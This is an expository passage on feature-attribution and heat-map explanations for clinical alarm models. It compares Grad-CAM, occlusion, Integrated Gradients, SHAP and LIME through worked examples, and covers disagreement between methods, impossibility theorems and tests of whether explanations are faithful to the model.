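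*αₖ* = average over positions of ∂*f*/∂*Aᵏ*

heat map = max(0, Σ *αₖAᵏ*)

It then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. This takes one forward and one backward pass, so it can run live on video. But the map is coarse. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a viewer can learn little from a smooth-looking patch of colour about which parts of a cell mattered.

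The averaging can also highlight the wrong place. Suppose one map contains the values 3 and 0 in two cells, with gradients of 0 and 0.8. The average gradient is 0.4, so Grad-CAM gives the first cell 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, even though the output doesn't respond to that cell. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell's value by its own gradient, so it gives the first cell 0.

### Which scores an alarm can compute in time

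| Method | Lactate | Blood pressure | Sum | Model runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 | *d* + 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2^*d* |
| LIME, with the weights above | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 | One per copy |

The gradient scores also add up to 2 here, but by coincidence. The earlier patient had the same gradient scores and an output of 1.8.

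A nurse reading a bar chart of the scores would conclude that lactate mattered three times as much as blood pressure if the chart showed Shapley values, twice as much if it showed Integrated Gradients, and just as much if it showed the gradient.

Whether a method can run live depends mostly on the model. COMPOSER is so small that 10,000 runs need only tens of millions of multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. Because COMPOSER runs hourly, the feature scores can also be ready before a nurse opens the chart.

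Feature scores take longer to compute for large models. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, timed SHAP explanations based on 512 subsets, using language models on a single graphics card. An explanation took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds with fast models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers in one pass, about 15 seconds with an ordinary language model limited to scoring one token (a word or piece of a word), and 4 to 41 minutes when the model wrote out its answers.

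The fastest times may be optimistic. Delaunay reports a peak rate of 40 requests a second for the quickest model, at which 512 requests would take nearly 13 seconds. Skipping 45 per cent of them as repeats, the largest saving reported, would cut this to about 7 seconds. The copies have words missing, so shorter inputs might explain some of the difference. Either way, an operator with 8 seconds to consider the advice could spend much of that time waiting for the explanation.

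### Choices that the operator never sees

So far the baseline has been (0, 0). A designer could reasonably use (1, 1) instead, perhaps because it represents a typical patient in the emergency department. The baseline output is *f*(1, 1) = 1, which leaves a rise of only 1 to explain. On the straight path from (1, 1) to (2, 1), both gradients are 1 throughout. Integrated Gradients gives lactate a score of (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 and blood pressure a score of (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. The Shapley values are also 1 and 0, because lactate adds 1 and blood pressure adds nothing, whichever feature is changed first.

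Blood pressure now has a score of zero, yet the output still depends on it. If *b* fell from 1 to 0.5, the output would fall from 2 to 1.5. The score is zero because this patient's blood pressure matches the baseline, but a nurse could easily read it as "blood pressure is irrelevant". Bilodeau and colleagues, whose impossibility theorems are covered in the next section, warn against this inference.

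Averaging over several baselines still requires choosing which baselines to include and how to weight them. With equal weight on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1.25 and 0.25, and a different mix of patients would give different numbers. The effect can be larger in real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline to an average baseline could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

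The substitute for a missing feature also affects the scores. A black patch may look like an object in a photograph, or like a flood in a radar image, where calm water usually appears dark. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested occlusion on a network that detects floods from satellite radar. They varied the size and shape of the patch and filled it in five ways, including the image's minimum value, the average for a class, a patch from elsewhere and the same pixels shuffled. Some of these settings produced contradictory heat maps for the same model. In text, a program can delete a word, which keeps the sentence looking natural, or replace it with a placeholder, which preserves the word order but may be a symbol the model has never seen.

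All these substitutes can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, especially when features are correlated. For example, very low blood pressure with normal lactate may be rare. The program can instead estimate the missing values from the remaining features, but this can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model's output equals *a*, and *b* always equals *a* in the data. A patient has a value of 2 for both features, and the average patient has 0. Replacing missing values with the average gives Shapley values of 2 for *a* and 0 for *b*. If the program instead infers *a* from *b*, the output is also 2 when only *b* is known, so each feature gets 1.

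Researchers disagree about which result is better. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues prefer straightforward replacement because the alternative confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues prefer the alternative for risk management because replacement tests the model on implausible cases. An engineer checking what the model uses should probably prefer scores of 2 and 0. A nurse told that both signs indicate a problem might be content with scores of 1 and 1, but would be wrong to conclude that the model used both signs.

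Grouping features can change which one ranks first. Suppose lactate scores 0.5 and three separate blood-pressure readings score 0.3 each. Lactate ranks first, but if the designer adds the three readings' scores together, blood pressure ranks first with 0.9. For a language model, a feature might be a word or one of the fragments the model splits it into. Delaunay points out that a blood-pressure reading such as "68/40" may be split too, and an operator could make little sense of a score for half a reading.

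The designer also has to choose whether to measure the output as a probability or as log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a probability and the probability of the opposite, and they keep changing when the probability is already close to 1. In an example from Delaunay, a triage note contains two warning signs, either of which would justify immediate care. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Under occlusion, the choice of scale can't change the order of the features, because the log-odds rise whenever the probability does. It can change the order under methods that average over subsets. When Delaunay planted rules in which any one of several words was enough, SHAP recovered 89 to 100 per cent of the links between those words on the log-odds scale and 57 to 82 per cent on the probability scale. The two scales did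 about equally well on rules that required both words.

Finally, the designer decides how many factors to list and whether to show each score's sign, which indicates whether the factor raised or lowered the risk. If four factors score 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27, a list of three leaves out one that scored almost as high as the others. If the designer ranks factors by size and ignores the signs, a factor that lowered the risk may be listed as a reason for the alarm.

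### How often methods disagree, and how data scientists choose

In a 2022 study, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often found that explanation methods disagreed about the same prediction, meaning that the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost none of them compared the raw scores, since different methods use different units.

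The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also appear in the same position. The lists "lactate, blood pressure, heart rate" and "lactate, heart rate, temperature" share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only lactate is in the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3.

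Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant, meaning they tended to rank those defendants' features in opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

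Feature agreement was somewhat higher for the defendants, but the study compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. There is much more room for disagreement when an alarm lists three factors out of 40.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations, with no time limit, and rated 68 per cent of the pairs as mostly or completely in disagreement. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the cases where it was an option, but chose gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, in only 7 per cent of the cases where it was. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

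Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. But they were specialists with as much time as they wanted, whereas a nurse normally sees one explanation and doesn't know that another method would have given a different one.

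*GRANITE* (2026) starts from the premise that methods disagree because they handle feature interactions and correlated features differently. It proposes dividing the input space into regions where these effects are small, so that the methods agree within each region. The worked example shows why this might work. The function is linear along the path from the baseline (1, 1) to the patient, and occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give scores of 1 and 0. When the baseline is (0, 0), the path crosses the bend in the function, and all three methods give different scores.

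The choice of model can also change the feature scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same method, SHAP, to models of different types that make the same predictions, and finds that their scores can still differ. A hospital that replaced one model with another might see the same alarms with different reasons attached, and nurses who had learned to recognise the old reasons would have to learn the new ones.

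*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but the methods could still all be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) instead presents disagreement as a source of insight into the model. That seems right for an engineer with a few hours to find out why two methods differ, but of little use to someone answering an alarm.

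### Whether the methods answer different questions

The best defence of methods that disagree is that they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if both methods use the same baseline, path and treatment of missing features. Otherwise it reflects only those choices. They suggest that anyone reporting a disagreement first check that both methods explain the same output and features, compare the baselines and the treatment of missing values, and measure each method's approximation error.

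The results of Krishna and colleagues partly support this. On the defendant and credit data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this if the first pair measures sensitivity to small changes and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline.

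The defence that different methods answer different questions helps less on the ward, because the screen shows "top factors" whichever question the designer chose. The differences between the questions can also be too fine for ordinary language. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from (0, 0) both divide the same rise of 2 between the same two features, yet one method gives blood pressure 0.67 and the other gives it 0.5. Very few users could say which of these questions they meant to ask.

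Sarpong and Commey therefore propose that anyone who publishes feature scores should report ten things. The right-hand column applies their checklist to the Shapley values in the worked example:

| What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | The alarm score *f*, for one patient |
| Features, grouping and display | Two features, ungrouped, both shown with signs |
| Baseline | (0, 0) |
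| Treatment of missing features | Replace with the baseline value |
| Path or sampling method | Both orders of arrival |
| Mathematical properties | Complete, with scores adding up to 2 |
| Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | Do the scores change if random numbers replace the model's parameters? |
| Measured faithfulness or stability | Not yet measured |
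| Known failures that may apply | Lactate and blood pressure often move together |

The checklist is a proposal for authors and reviewers, and no standards body has adopted it. A hospital could also ask a vendor to complete its ten items before buying an alarm, when staff still have time to read the answers. If the vendor can't name the baseline, the hospital can't know what a score of zero beside "blood pressure" means. Completing the checklist would not make the scores more faithful or easier for a nurse to understand.

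## What feature scores cannot tell an operator about the model

Even if a vendor has completed the whole checklist and computed the feature scores exactly, a score of +1 for lactate may not mean that a higher lactate would have produced a higher risk score, though a nurse might reasonably read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) proved that for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods, no way of reading the scores guarantees a better answer to questions like this than guessing.

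### Two models with the same feature score

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let *t* be a rescaled lactate value, and take two models:

*g*(*t*) = 2*t* up to *t* = 1, and 3 − *t* after that

*h*(*t*) = *t*/2

The patient has *t* = 2 and the baseline is 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires it to receive the whole rise, so its score is +1 in both models. (For *g*, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 2 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second half, which gives 0.5, and multiplies this by the distance of 2.)

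Near the patient, however, the two models move in opposite directions:

| Model | Feature score at *t* = 2 | Output at 1.8 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | +1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| *h* | +1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |

A feature score measures how much a feature contributed to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. The nurse wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if the feature changed slightly from the patient's current value, which the score doesn't show. Even when a feature has a large positive score, increasing it further could lower the output.

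A network can produce *g* with only two of the units described at the start, since *g*(*t*) = 2 × max(0, *t*) − 3 × max(0, *t* − 1) for any lactate value of zero or more. A network trained on hospital records might learn such a bend if staff treated patients with very high values so intensively that more of them survived. Lipton's asthma example worked in much the same way.

### Why no reading of the scores is sure to beat a guess

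Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test, which uses evidence to choose between two claims. Here the evidence is the feature score, and the claims are that a small increase in lactate would raise the model's output and that it would lower it. The test's sensitivity is the probability of concluding "lowers" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability of concluding "raises" when that is true. Because the user doesn't know which model is in use, Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each measure across all the models it could be.

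Suppose a test returns "lowers" with probability *p* when the score is +1. It is then correct with probability *p* if the model is *g* and with probability 1 − *p* if the model is *h*. Its worst-case sensitivity is therefore at most *p* and its worst-case specificity at most 1 − *p*, so their sum is at most 1. Someone who ignored the screen and guessed "lowers" with probability *p* would achieve a sum of exactly 1. Telling the user the patient's lactate, the baseline and the output wouldn't help, because all three are the same for both models.

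The theorem extends this argument to models with many features and to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that when models are added together, their feature scores add up too. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, these methods give each feature a score equal to the change in its own function between the baseline and the patient.

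The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, the class must contain models that behave in either of the two ways near the patient and can take other shapes further away. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

The proof keeps the model fixed near the patient and changes it on the way to the baseline. For one feature, choose any score *s* and any local slope *m*, and define

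*u*(*t*) = *s* + *m*(*t* − 2) for *t* of 1.5 or more

with a straight line from 0 at the baseline up or down to meet it at *t* = 1.5. At *t* = 2 the output is *s*, so the feature score is *s*, whatever the slope. With *s* = 1, the slope could be −1, 0 or 10. Adding a second function of this kind for blood pressure produces a model whose screen reads "lactate +1.5, blood pressure +0.5", while small changes in either feature could push the output in either direction. If the method averages over many baselines, the same adjustment works as long as some of them lie outside the region that the proof keeps fixed.

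Sarpong and Commey value properties such as completeness partly because they are theorems about a method and hold for every model. But completeness guarantees only that the feature scores add up correctly, not that they show what the model would do with a different input.

### Conclusions that the score does not support

As *g* shows, an operator cannot safely conclude from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the risk score. This is the most tempting mistake, and researchers sometimes encourage it. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain predictions of surgical risk, says that a positive score means "the feature generally increases the output of the model". This is defensible if it means that the feature raised this particular output relative to the baseline, but a surgeon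 could easily take it to mean that more of the feature brings more risk.

Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature score does not show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the risk score. Suppose the weight on systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two usual readings) is −0.05, the patient's pressure is 90 and the baseline is 120. The feature score is −0.05 × (90 − 120) = +1.5, but raising the pressure would lower the risk score. A reader who knows the baseline can recover the weight by dividing 1.5 by −30, but a nurse who sees only a red bar labelled "blood pressure +1.5" has to know already that the pressure is low and that low pressure is dangerous.

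A score of zero doesn't mean that the feature is irrelevant either. As the last section showed, the patient's value may match the baseline. A rise and a fall in the model's output can also cancel out. Suppose the output equals *t* up to *t* = 1 and 2 − *t* after that. At *t* = 2, the output and the feature score are both 0, yet raising *t* to 2.2 would lower the output by 0.2.

A feature can affect a model's output even if its SHAP value is zero for every patient in the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with two features, where all the real data lie on a ring. The model's output varies with the first feature around the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. This happens because SHAP combines feature values from different data points and so evaluates the model at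 points off the ring, where the researchers chose the outputs to hide the dependence.

They also found a way to check whether a model can do without a feature. An engineer shuffles each column of the data separately, so that every combination of values can occur. If the feature's SHAP value is zero for all of those combinations, the model can do without it. If the scores are only close to zero, the guarantee is weaker. For a model with *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, an average absolute score of *ε* guarantees that some model without the feature has a mean squared difference from the original of less than *d*²*ε*. With 10 features and an average score of 0.001, that limit is 0.1, which still allows typical differences of about 0.3 between the two models' outputs. The guarantee also applies only to the model as a whole, so it may help an engineer who wants to remove a feature, but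 a nurse can't use it to work out what a zero means for one patient.

"Treat the top factor and the risk will fall" is a different kind of mistake, because it confuses the model with the patient. To believe it, the nurse must assume that a lower lactate value would lower the model's output, which, by the theorem, she can't infer from the score. She must also assume that whatever lowers the value makes the patient better, which is a claim about medicine and could be false even if she knew the model perfectly. For example, a drug that brings down a fever may also bring down a sepsis score while the infection continues.

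A model can also use a feature that has no connection with illness. Suppose a pressure sensor reads too high or too low depending on how the patient's arm is positioned, and a second sensor records the position. The best model will use the second reading to correct the first. Arm position then gets a feature score, though it doesn't indicate how ill the patient is. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give suppressors non-zero importance. These scores correctly show that the model uses arm position, but a nurse who repositioned the arm to reduce the patient's risk would change only the sensor readings.

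### Whether trained networks behave like the worst case

Under the theorem, no reading of SHAP scores is guaranteed to be right for every model in the class. The scores may still usually be right for the networks that training produces, as opposed to models designed to make SHAP fail. A user might accept that, as people accept many tests that work well without a guarantee.

Bilodeau and colleagues also compared the methods experimentally, on tasks that included recourse (finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome) and identifying spurious features (those the model should not depend on). Choosing a cut-off, such as "call the feature relevant if its score is above 0.2", turns a feature score into a test. The paper plots how sensitivity trades off against specificity as the cut-off moves, with random guessing shown as a diagonal line. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did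 little better than random guessing, and a simple procedure that evaluated the model repeatedly could outperform far more elaborate methods. The paper gives curves but no table of success rates, so its results are better evidence that the failure occurs in trained networks than of how often an operator would encounter it.

A more recent experiment on images measured a related failure. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark partly covered 80 per cent of the dog pictures but only 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In a second version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it didn't help to distinguish them. A third version had no watermarks.

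The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. When the test pictures had the same pattern of watermarks, these networks ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 89 per cent on all three kinds of test data.

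The feature scores did not reveal which networks had learned the shortcut, because the watermark stood out in all three groups rather than mainly in the first. Across five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, whether the test picture contained a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance given to the watermarked area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The heat maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

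Some of these heat maps may have described their networks accurately. The networks trained without watermarks scored 87 per cent instead of 90 when half the pictures were marked, so the watermarks did affect them. But someone who saw a highlighted watermark and concluded that the network had learned to use it as a shortcut would have been wrong about two of the three groups. The experiment covers only one kind of network, a simple task and the methods' default settings. Still, a drone operator or radiologist who uses a heat map to check whether a model is relying on the right part of the image is making much the same inference.

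A pattern in a network's heat map may be an accident of the random starting point of its training. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers trained the same kind of network on the same data from different random starting points. All the networks were accurate, but their heat maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter. It is also hard to tell what a pattern means. If the T-wave (the bump that follows each beat) is highlighted, the network might have responded to its height, its shape or the interval that it ends.

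Networks with similar outputs can calculate them differently, so these differences don't show that the heat maps were wrong. Suppose *a* and *b* are two blood tests that almost always give the same value. One network may learn to use *a* and another *b*, with equal accuracy. If retraining switches the hospital's model from *a* to *b*, a faithful list of feature scores has to change too. A list that stays the same must either misdescribe one of the networks or leave the two tests unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* states this conflict as a general theorem about features that move together. The paper is a preprint and others still need to check its wider claims, but the example shows the basic conflict. Vital signs and lab values often move together, so hospitals should expect to face this conflict.

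### When the scores do support a conclusion

Users can learn more from feature scores when they know more about the model. If they know it is linear, they can calculate a feature's weight from its score, the patient's value and the baseline, as long as the value differs from the baseline. They can then use the weight to work out how raising or lowering that feature by any amount would change the model's output.

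The theorem also does not apply to questions about infinitesimal changes, because the gradient answers them by definition. At *t* = 2 the gradient of *g* is −1 and that of *h* is 0.5, so the gradient distinguishes the two functions. But operators rarely ask about infinitesimal changes. Raising *t* from 0.95 to 1.8, for example, lowers the output of *g* from 1.9 to 1.2, even though the gradient at 0.95 is 2, which suggests that a higher value means a higher output.

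A gradient can be useless even for fairly small changes. Adding the ripple 0.01 × sin(1000*t*) to *h* never moves the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the gradient swing between −9.5 and 10.5, depending on the patient's exact value of *t*. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalised this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They compare the set of models that remain possible once a user has seen the output with the set that remains once the user has also seen the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex, measured by how well its models can fit random labels.

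By this standard, a user learns nothing substantial about a model from its gradients if the user knows only that its function is differentiable (has a slope everywhere). SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change, also fail when the class of possible models is too broad, so using them instead of feature scores doesn't avoid the problem. Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless" unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. They find it hard to imagine such explanations satisfying the EU's AI Act.

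That conclusion seems too strong for practice. A regulator may accept less than a mathematical guarantee, and an engineer usually knows more about a model than that its output has a slope everywhere. Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. But the result does mean that the developer has to supply the extra knowledge, since a nurse has no way of finding it out.

Günther and colleagues suggest what that knowledge might be. SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees, and gradients are informative when a model has limited slopes and curvature. Suppose a developer could certify that the slope never changes by more than 1 for each unit of *t*. If the slope at the patient's value is 0.5, then raising *t* by *s* must change the output by at least 0.5*s* − 0.5*s*². This is positive for any rise smaller than 1, so the nurse could trust that such a rise increases the output. The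 developer could also certify that the same explanation holds throughout a stated range around the patient's values.

A better baseline can also help. With *g*, moving the baseline from 0 to 1.8 changes the feature score from +1 to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which shows the fall. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods (2025)* argues that the best baseline in medicine is a counterfactual, a similar patient for whom the model would give a different answer. If the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly, using an approximate counterfactual closer to the true one reduces the upper bound on the error in the Integrated Gradients scores, but the error for a particular patient may not fall. The designer also has to find a suitable counterfactual and check the smoothness, which is difficult for a deep network.

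### Querying the model directly

If the nurse wants to know what the model would output at a higher or lower lactate, a program can change the lactate and run the model again. In the one-feature example, when the input rises from 1.8 to 2.2, the output of *g* falls from 1.2 to 0.8, while the output of *h* rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The designer has to decide which feature to change, in which direction and by how much. This is an advantage because it forces someone to specify the question, which feature scores leave vague.

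Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach. The number of runs it needs depends on the question. Two runs are enough to compare two particular values, but they don't show what happens at 1.9, where the output could dip or jump unless the model is smooth. A question about a whole range of values needs more runs, and a question about many features changing together needs far more. If every combination of a low, a current and a high value is tested, each extra feature triples the number of runs, from 9 for two features to 59,049 for ten and about 12 billion billion for COMPOSER's 40.

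If each run takes 26 milliseconds, as assumed earlier, the 59,049 runs for ten features would take more than 25 minutes, too long for someone answering an alarm. A live system with a model of that speed could therefore answer only narrow questions, such as whether the alarm would still sound if the lactate value were normal. An engineer could ask the broad questions before the hospital bought the system.

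Direct querying has a further limit that more computing power doesn't remove. The altered input may describe a patient who couldn't exist. Take the two blood tests that almost always agree, and suppose a network has learned

*q*(*a*, *b*) = 6*a* − 5*b*

For any patient whose two results are equal, this is simply *a*, so the network looks sensible on real data. For a patient with 2 on both tests, the output is 2. Now a program raises one result at a time to see what matters:

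| Query | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise *a* alone to 2.2 | 3.2 | +1.2 |
| Raise *b* alone to 2.2 | 1 | −1 |
| Raise both to 2.2 | 2.2 | +0.2 |

All three answers are correct about the network, but only the last describes a patient the nurse might meet. Someone who saw only the second row would think a worse result on test *b* was a good sign. The ring in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' example shows the same problem, because training does little to constrain what a model does with combinations of values that never occur.

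A designer can reduce the problem by changing related features together, or by comparing the outputs for real patients whose lactate differs slightly, but neither method isolates the effect of one feature. If real patients with higher lactate also have lower blood pressure, the comparison shows the effect of both. An engineer looking for a fault, such as two lab values that the network offsets against each other, would also want the unrealistic queries, because a mislabelled sample or broken sensor could produce those inputs.

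## Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An engineer who can query a model can test the explanations shown beside its alarms. The engineer turns an explanation into a prediction, such as "without this lactate value, the risk score would be much lower", and runs the model to check it. A hospital would do this in the weeks before it buys or updates an alarm, because a nurse can't do it at the bedside. Each of the five common tests can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

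### Randomising the model's parameters

The evaluator computes the feature scores, replaces the model's trained parameters with random numbers, and computes the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the whole network at once, one layer after another until all were random, or a single layer while the others kept their trained values. For a linear model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient scores are *w*₁ and *w*₂, so new parameters always give new scores. In a companion test, the evaluator trains a second model on data with shuffled labels and compares its explanations with the original's.

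Some popular methods failed even though their heat maps looked sharp and sensible. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

Later studies found that a method can also fail for reasons unrelated to the parameters. Grad-CAM's maps are so coarse that they look alike before and after randomisation, according to *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the 2018 tests ignored the signs of the scores. If randomisation changes two scores from +2 and −1 to −2 and +1, the explanation has reversed, but without signs the scores are 2 and 1 both times.

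The choice of task also affects whether a method passes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained more than one object, and trained one model to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed, highlighting the right object for each model. None of these papers disputes that a good explanation should depend on the model's parameters, but they show that one failed test is weak evidence against a method.

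A pass is weak evidence as well. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a new image model, found little similarity between the heat maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that this suggests the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. That conclusion is too generous, because if a programmer reversed the sign of every gradient score, the scores would show the opposite of the truth but still change with the parameters and pass. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. SHAP and LIME also pass it easily, because they work from the model's outputs and so will nearly always change when randomisation changes those outputs.

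### Planting a shortcut

A harder test uses a case where the evaluator knows the answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for models that classify text. The evaluator plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a meaningless word that accompanies one label, checks that the trained model relies on it, and then sees whether the explanation ranks it near the top. If the evaluator plants *g* words, the usual measure is

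precision = (planted words among the top *g*) / *g*

Delaunay ran a version of this test on language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. Delaunay added a rule to the prompt, for instance that any note containing the word "velvet" needs immediate care. The notes were routine, and without the rule the model gave "immediate" a probability below 2 per cent. The smallest model followed the added rules only 34 per cent of the time, against 88 to 97 per cent for the larger ones, so Delaunay scored only the cases where the model had followed the rule, since a faithful explanation should not include a rule that the model ignored.

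| Rule planted in the question | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Either of two words is enough | 71% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Any of three words is enough | 64% | 57% | 100% | 41% |
| Both words are needed | 100% | 98% | 100% | 23% |

Occlusion works poorly on redundant words, as it does on redundant findings, because when one word is hidden, the remaining word keeps the probability at 0.97 or higher. But each row comes from only 22 to 28 evaluations, and the jump from 0 to 41 per cent for a random ranking suggests that chance affected the results.

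A pass can also mislead, because a code word that overturns the model's answer is much easier to find than a lab value that changes it slightly. A method may also highlight a striking feature whether or not the model has learned to rely on it, as happened with the watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiment. The evaluator therefore needs a second model that never learned the shortcut, and should count a pass only if the explanations for the two models differ.

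Researchers have often given medical heat maps a simpler test. On a chest X-ray, for example, a radiologist outlines the diseased area and the evaluator measures how well the heat map matches it:

intersection over union = area in both the outline and the heat map / area in either

If the heat map and the radiologist's outline each cover 100 squares and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A cruder version checks only whether the hottest point lies inside the outline. Sarpong and Commey object that such scores don't separate plausibility from faithfulness. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia from a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful heat map would highlight the corner and score zero, while an unfaithful one that always highlighted the lungs could score well. The evaluator can't tell from a low score whether the heat map is wrong or the model is using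 the wrong part of the image. A planted shortcut lets the evaluator compare the heat map with what the model is known to have used, rather than with what a radiologist would have used.

### Deleting or keeping the top features

For a real alarm nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the evaluator has to change the input and watch the output. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's output for the patient and *R* the features that the explanation names. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for explanations of text:

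comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, meaning that the output falls sharply when the named features are removed, and low on sufficiency, meaning that those features alone produce nearly the same output. Evaluators often compute both scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of features and average the results.

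The two measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a model might output 0.9 for a patient when given the full record, which contains several readings. One explanation lists feature 1 as the top factor, and another lists feature 2.

| Top factor | Output with only this feature | Output without this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
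| Feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Feature 1 scores higher on sufficiency because it is stronger evidence by itself. Feature 2 scores higher on comprehensiveness because the rest of the record largely makes up for removing feature 1 but not for removing feature 2.

When the nurse suspects a faulty reading, comprehensiveness is the better guide. If the alarm sounds above 0.7, she should check feature 2 first, because the alarm would stop without it (0.6) but continue without feature 1 (0.8). Sufficiency is better when she wants to know which single reading comes closest to justifying the alarm.

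The main weakness of both measures is that deleting features, like occlusion, can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The output may then fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing feature was important. The network from the last section that had learned 6*a* − 5*b* is an extreme case. For a patient with 2 on both blood tests, setting *a* to zero changes the output from 2 to −10, and setting *b* to zero changes it from 2 to 12. The comprehensiveness scores are therefore 12 and −10, which give very little information about how the network behaves on real patients.

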